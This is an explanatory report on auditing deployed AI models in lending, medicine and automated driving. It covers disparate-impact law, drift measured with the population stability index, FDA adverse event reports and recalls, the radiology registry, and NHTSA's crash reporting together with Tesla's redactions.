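### The law in late 2026

US lending law has traditionally covered two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means basing a decision on race or another protected characteristic, or on a close stand-in for one. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice disadvantages one group and either serves no legitimate business need or could be replaced by a less discriminatory practice that serves the need equally well. Upstart's monitor looked for such alternatives because of the disparate impact rule.

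The rule has lost much of its federal support. On 22 April 2026 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) published a regulation, effective 21 July, stating that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, the main federal law on lending discrimination, does not cover disparate impact. Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul* reports that the bureau received about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed, and adopted the regulation as proposed. The National Consumer Law Center's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections*, which criticises the change, dates the old standard to 1977. The regulation also restricts special programmes for disadvantaged borrowers, such as the one Upstart had suggested.

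Greenberg Traurig's *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards* notes that courts may not accept the CFPB's interpretation. A CFPB regulation also cannot overrule the Supreme Court's 2015 decision to allow disparate impact claims under the Fair Housing Act, which covers home loans. A statistical gap can still lead an examiner to evidence of disparate treatment. But for most personal loans and credit cards, federal rules no longer give lenders a reason to look for a fairer model.

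States can still act under their own laws. In July 2025 the student lender Earnest agreed to pay Massachusetts $2.5 million. DLA Piper's *State action targets use of biased AI underwriting models* (2025) explains that the state accused Earnest of failing to reduce the risk that its AI models would harm Black, Hispanic and non-citizen applicants. The allegations also covered "knockout rules" that Earnest applied in a three-stage process, according to ABA Banking Journal's *Mass. AG reaches settlement with student loan firm for $2.5M* (2025). The settlement requires Earnest to set up a detailed governance system for its models. Because the case settled, no court ruled on how the state had measured the harm.

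The EU's AI Act addresses missing group data by allowing vendors of high-risk systems to use sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity or health, when this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The vendor must first conclude that other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be enough. It must also protect the sensitive data, keep other parties from accessing them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias.

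This permits the use of such data but does not require anyone to collect them, so a European lender that has never asked customers about their ethnicity still has to ask or estimate it. The ban on access by other parties protects the people in the records, but it also means that a private auditor could not receive the file. The auditor would have to send the vendor a test to run and get back only the totals for each group.

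## How are drift and failures noticed once a model is in use?

An audit measures one version of a model on the people scored in one period. Afterwards, a bank may attract different borrowers, a recession may make the same borrowers riskier, or the vendor may update the model.

| Change | Example from lending | What reveals it |
|---|---|---|
| Different people (covariate shift) | The bank starts advertising to students | The inputs and the spread of scores |
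| Same people, different risk (concept drift) | Interest rates rise, and borrowers with the same records default more often | Outcomes |
| Different model | The vendor retrains the model | The version history, or new scores for old test cases |

The table uses the technical names from *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025).

An outsider who receives only monthly totals of scores can see that the scores have shifted, but not why. If the share of high-risk scores jumps in March, the bank may have new customers or the vendor may have released a new version. Resubmitting old test cases would reveal a new version. Nobody can detect concept drift, a change in how inputs relate to outcomes, from the scores alone.

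*From model failure to system harm* cites a 2026 analysis which found that 44.9% of FDA-authorised radiology AI devices had received software updates, though not every update changes the model. Local retraining is harder to track, because when a hospital retrains Epic's sepsis model, the new version doesn't appear on any public list.

### The population stability index

Banks often look for drift with the population stability index (PSI), which compares the spread of scores today with the spread when the bank built or last validated the model. The formula is

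PSI = Σ (pⱼ − qⱼ) × ln(pⱼ ÷ qⱼ)

Here qⱼ is the share of people who used to fall in score band j, pⱼ is the share now, and ln is the natural logarithm. The index is zero if no band's share has changed and positive otherwise.

| Score band | Share before | Share now | Contribution to the index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low risk | 50% | 40% | −0.10 × ln(0.8) = 0.022 |
| Medium risk | 30% | 30% | 0 |
| High risk | 20% | 30% | 0.10 × ln(1.5) = 0.041 |

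The total is about 0.06. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* (2023) sets out the usual rule of thumb, in which a value below 0.1 means no substantial change, 0.1 to 0.25 a small change, and more than 0.25 a substantial one. This shift would therefore not set off an alarm, even though the high-risk band has grown by half. If the bank refuses everyone in that band, it now turns away 3,000 of every 10,000 applicants instead of 2,000. An auditor should track the band that triggers a decision separately from the index.

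The fixed limits also ignore sample size. *A critical review of existing and new population stability testing procedures* points out that the value needed to show a real change depends on the number of people and the number of bands. Even if nothing has changed, chance gives an average index of roughly

(k − 1) × (1/n + 1/m)

for k bands and samples of n and m people. With ten bands and 200 people in each sample, that is 0.09, and a perfectly stable model would exceed 0.1 about a third of the time. With three bands and 10,000 people in each sample, the average is 0.0004, so the 0.06 in the example would be a real change. The index also becomes infinite if a band is empty in one sample but not the other.

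Chance can also hide a shift. *A proposed simulation technique for population stability testing in credit risk scorecards* (2022) simulated data with a built-in shift of about 0.25, and 27.5% of the samples measured below the 0.25 limit. This is unsurprising for a shift so close to the limit, but a bank that treats 0.25 as a sharp cutoff would miss many such cases.

### Why input checks cannot replace outcomes

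Suppose a model predicts that 3% of a bank's borrowers will default, and then a recession doubles the rate to 6%. If the same kinds of people keep applying, the inputs and scores stay the same and the index is zero. The index can also jump to 0.3 when a bank opens branches in a poorer region, even if the model predicts default there as accurately as anywhere else. A shift in scores is a reason to investigate, but checking whether the model has become less accurate requires data on outcomes.

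Outcomes can also be misleading, partly because they arrive late. In an invented example, a model predicted that 3% of borrowers would default within two years, and the lender has been growing fast.

| Loans made | Number | Defaults so far | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two years ago | 10,000 | 400 | 4.0% |
| Six months ago | 30,000 | 150 | 0.5% |
| All | 40,000 | 550 | 1.4% |

Most of these loans are too new to judge, so the overall default rate of 1.4% makes the model look too cautious, even though the older loans defaulted more often than it predicted. A fair comparison measures each group of loans at the same age. If only 0.3% of the older loans had defaulted by six months, the newer ones are doing worse, and the lender has a warning 18 months before the full results. This is only a warning, because early defaults may have different causes from later ones.

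The vendor may have replaced the model by the time the two-year results arrive. Without stored version numbers, the lender could then attribute the old model's mistakes to the new one.

### When a useful alert looks like a false alarm

An alert can also lead staff to prevent the outcome it predicted, and the more often they succeed, the less accurate the model appears. Suppose a hospital model flags 100 patients as likely to need intensive care, and 40 of them would need it without extra treatment. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent 15 of the transfers. The hospital then records only 25 of the flagged patients as needing intensive care, so the model's positive predictive value appears to be 25% instead of 40%.

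Retraining on these records could do real harm. The new version would learn that such patients usually recover on an ordinary ward, and might stop flagging the people whom the alerts had been helping. (Sepsis alerts can have the opposite effect and make a model look more accurate than it is.)

A factory can often check a model's warning by inspecting the replaced part. If the warning was for a pump, engineers can open the old one and look for worn bearings. Hospitals have no equally direct check, but they can compare patients just above the alert threshold with those just below it, who are similar except for the alert. If 20% of the patients just below the threshold need intensive care and 12% of those just above it do, the alerts are probably preventing some transfers to intensive care. This comparison requires many patients and gives little information about those with much higher scores.

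Withholding some alerts at random would give a clearer answer. That may be acceptable for pumps, but it is hard to defend for patients unless doctors seriously doubt that the alerts help. A hospital that runs a model silently before launch gets a baseline without this dilemma, though the baseline becomes outdated as patients and treatments change.

### What adverse event reports show

Makers of medical devices must tell the FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. The agency publishes the reports in a database called MAUDE. Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to a set of 823 AI devices. One system that identifies microbes accounted for 319 reports, and one blood glucose monitor for 275. (The paper's text attributes more than 98% of the reports to fewer than five devices, but in its own table the four most-reported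 product types account for 82%.)

These counts do not show that the two products are unsafe. The database does not record how often people use each device, and the two makers may be more diligent about reporting. Many of the glucose monitor reports described user error, such as using an expired cartridge of test strips. The only two deaths in the data also involved this monitor, but both reports indicated that the device was not the cause.

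None of the 943 reports gave the location of the event, and 32% gave no date. An auditor could not tell from these records whether failures clustered at one hospital or followed an update.

The main problem is that the FDA collects reports of single events, while drift and bias show up only across many patients. Better record-keeping would not fix this. Babic and colleagues give the example of a device that tells each of 100 patients they have an 80% chance of a disease, when only 30 of them have it. The device is badly miscalibrated, but no single healthy patient proves a malfunction, because one in five patients with an 80% risk should be healthy. Doctors may also ignore a tool they find useless, and then nobody files a report.

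Babic and colleagues propose that makers tell the FDA every three months about significant changes to the training data or the conditions of use. They also suggest that the agency consider labels like the model cards for US health record software.

### What recalls add

A recall is stronger evidence of a problem, although in the US the term also covers corrections such as a software fix. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) covers 903 AI devices that the FDA had authorised by August 2024. Makers had recalled 43 of them (4.8%), and the median time from authorisation to recall was 458 days. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* reported recalls for 5.8% of devices cleared up to July 2023.

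| Type of device | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| With a clinical performance study | 505 | 2.6% |
| Without one | 218 | 7.8% |
| No information about a study | 180 | 7.2% |
| Software alone | 664 | 2.1% |
| Software combined with hardware | 239 | 12.1% |

In the top rows, the recall rate is two thirds lower for devices with clinical studies, but the studies may not explain all of the difference. Devices with hardware had a much higher recall rate than software alone, and the two groups may differ in how often they had studies. After adjusting for such differences, Ren and colleagues estimated that a typical device with no safety reports had a 3.7% chance of recall within a year if it had a study and 4.9% if it didn't. Both estimates are very uncertain, and their ranges overlap almost completely.

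The most useful result for an outside monitor is that the public records gave little warning. Of the 43 recalled devices, 22 had no matching report in MAUDE and no matching safety notice from any of the 18 European countries the researchers searched. Some reports may exist under a different product name, but an absence of reports is still poor evidence that a device works.

### Change plans and registries

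US medical device makers normally need a new FDA review before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has let them get certain changes approved in advance, under a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, how the maker will test each one, and the risks. For example, the FDA might allow a vendor to retrain an X-ray model on images from new scanners, provided its sensitivity stays above 90% on a fixed test set. The vendor would then need no further review to release a version that passed.

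A plan for future updates suits models that change often, and it lets the FDA set conditions before anyone knows whether an update will meet them. But the vendor runs the tests and usually keeps the results in its own files. An outsider may learn from the public summary that a device has such a plan, but not which version a hospital is using or how that version scored.

In September 2025 the FDA asked for public comment on how to measure the performance of AI devices in real use, including how to detect drift and what should trigger a response. The request created no new duties for makers or hospitals.

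Radiologists have started to collect such data themselves. The American College of Radiology (2024) launched Assess-AI, a registry that gathers the results of imaging models along with patient demographics, scan details and information from the radiologist's report. Each facility can compare its results with those of others that use the same or similar products. *American College of Radiology expands tools to help practices evaluate imaging AI* (Fornell) reports that the registry uses de-identified reports, and that a change of equipment, scanning protocol or patients can affect how well a model works. In 2026 the college also approved a practice guideline on imaging AI, with steps that facilities can follow (American College of Radiology, 2026).

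Comparing sites can help find the cause of a problem. Suppose a model that detects bleeding in the brain agrees with radiologists on 92% of scans at every hospital that uses it. If agreement falls to 80% at one hospital, the cause is probably local, such as a new scanner. If it falls at all of them in the same week, the vendor has probably changed the model.

However, a model can agree with radiologists and still be wrong, because a radiologist who saw its result before writing the report may have repeated its mistake. The registry is also meant to inform radiology facilities rather than the public, so a patient or an independent researcher may learn little from it.

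### What US carmakers must report

The most detailed public record of failures in an industrial AI product covers crashes on US roads. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, has required vehicle makers and operators to report crashes that involve automation. The current order, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

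The order separates driver assistance, where the car can steer and brake but the driver must stay attentive, from automated driving, where the system does all the driving in at least some conditions. It covers crashes on public roads in which the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before impact.

| Result of the crash | Driver assistance | Automated driving |
|---|---|---|
| Death, trip to hospital, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian or cyclist struck | Report within 5 days | Report within 5 days |
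| Vehicle towed away | No report | Report within 5 days |
| Only property damage, over $1,000 | No report | Report the next month |
| Only property damage, up to $1,000 | No report | Report the next month if the vehicle hit something or was the only one involved |

A firm that fails to report can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day. Before the 2025 amendment, firms also had to report driver-assistance crashes in which a vehicle was towed, so a drop in the count after June 2025 would not show that the systems had become safer.

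Makers may claim three fields as confidential business information: the version of the automation system, whether the vehicle was operating in conditions the system was designed for, and the written account of the crash. NHTSA tells makers to keep these claims narrow and to mark the specific words they want to protect in the account.

The reports have had some effect. According to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026), the agency received reports of 517 alleged automated-driving crashes and 787 alleged driver-assistance crashes between June and the end of 2025. Its discussions with the firms contributed to seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls by July 2026. NHTSA is also drafting a proposal to make the order a permanent regulation.

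The order does not collect mileage, so nobody can calculate crash rates from the reports. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities; Submission to the Office of Management and Budget* (2026) describes the order as an early-warning system that is not designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency declined to add mileage or independent checks, arguing that both would increase the burden on firms and that checks would delay reports. It can still demand mileage in an investigation. NHTSA also warns that two reports in the public data may describe the same crash, and acknowledges that firms sometimes confused driver assistance with automated driving in earlier reports.

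### What outsiders learned anyway

Lambert (2026), writing for the electric vehicle news site Electrek, reports in *Tracking the fatal Tesla Autopilot and FSD crashes hidden in its data* that Tesla files about 85% of driver-assistance crash reports. Tesla has withheld the written account in 99.9% of its reports, while GM, Ford, Honda and Toyota withhold almost none. Lambert acknowledges that Tesla drivers probably cover more miles with these systems than drivers of other makes, so Tesla's large share of crashes does not by itself show that its product is worse.

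He and his colleagues found a way around some of the redactions. The public reports still give the city, month, vehicle, road, speed before the crash and time of the incident. The reporters convert the time to the local time zone and look for a matching crash in the local news, which has let them link redacted reports to particular deaths. In another article, *Tesla confirms Autopilot/FSD was 'engaged' when car crossed a median*, Lambert (2026) reported that, according to Tesla's own data, driver assistance was on in a Tesla that crossed a highway median and killed a man. In *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes*, Popa (2026) described two fatal crashes in which Teslas had been stationary in live traffic lanes, for reasons Tesla had withheld.

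These matches do not prove that the software caused the crashes. A car at 65 mph covers more than half a mile in 30 seconds, and the driver could have taken over in that time. The written account might settle the question, but the public cannot read it. The matches also show that redaction protected the company much more than it protected the victims' families, since the remaining details were enough to connect a report to a named person.

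Tesla discloses some details of incidents. The Machine Record's *A Tesla autonomous vehicle (Tesla Model Y) was involved in a crash* reproduces a summary from a September 2026 report on a Tesla automated vehicle that drove over a pothole in Dallas at about 29 mph. A passenger later claimed to have sought medical care.

Consumer Reports objected in *CR Comments to NHTSA on Crash Reporting for Automated Driving Systems* that NHTSA's crash-reporting order lets firms hide critical details. NHTSA replied that federal law prevents it from releasing confidential business information, even to state governments, but that it would keep reviewing whether it could publish more. Some redaction is reasonable, because a crash account could reveal how a system's sensors or software work. But a firm that blacks out nearly every account is not making the narrow confidentiality claims that NHTSA asked for.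 Hiding the software version is even harder to justify, because Tesla owners can read it on the car's screen.

Insurance claims are another source of evidence, which carmakers do not control. In December 2024 the reinsurer Swiss Re and Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, published a comparison covering 25.3 million driverless miles. Waymo's cars had 9 liability claims for property damage and 2 for injury. Human drivers would be expected to have about 78 for property damage and 26 for injury over the same distance. Waymo helped write the study, and two injury claims is a very small number, but the comparison includes mileage, which NHTSA's data lack.

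Insurance claims are less informative about driver assistance, because insurers usually know whether a car has the system but not whether it was on. US insurance researchers who studied Nissan and BMW cars in 2024 found no convincing evidence that partial automation prevents crashes.

### The least an outside monitor needs

To follow a model in use, a monitor needs four kinds of record, none of which includes the parameters or the training data.

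| Record | What it should contain | What a monitor would miss without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The date of every change to the model, its inputs or its alert threshold, including local retraining | Whether a change in results came from the model |
| Score distributions | Monthly counts in fixed score bands, for each version | A shift in who is scored, long before outcomes arrive |
| Outcomes | Counts by score band, version and group, with a fixed waiting period and a note of any action taken | A fall in accuracy, or a bias |
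| Incident reports | What happened, the version in use, and how often people used the model that month | Rare failures that averages hide |

Suppose the share of patients in a hospital model's high-risk band rises from 20% to 30% in March. If the version history shows no change and the same proportion of flagged patients turn out to be ill as before, the hospital is probably treating sicker people and the model is working. If the vendor released an update on 3 March and the proportion of flagged patients who turn out to be ill falls by a third, the extra alerts are probably false alarms. Without the version history, the monitor would have to guess whether the patients or the model had changed.

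The deployer can usually provide score distributions and outcomes as totals, without releasing anyone's records. Incident reports need more care, as the matched Tesla crashes show. The version history has to come mainly from the vendor. A hospital or bank can require it in the purchase contract, along with notice before each update. US nuclear plants have a similar duty to tell their regulator when an error changes their safety analysis.
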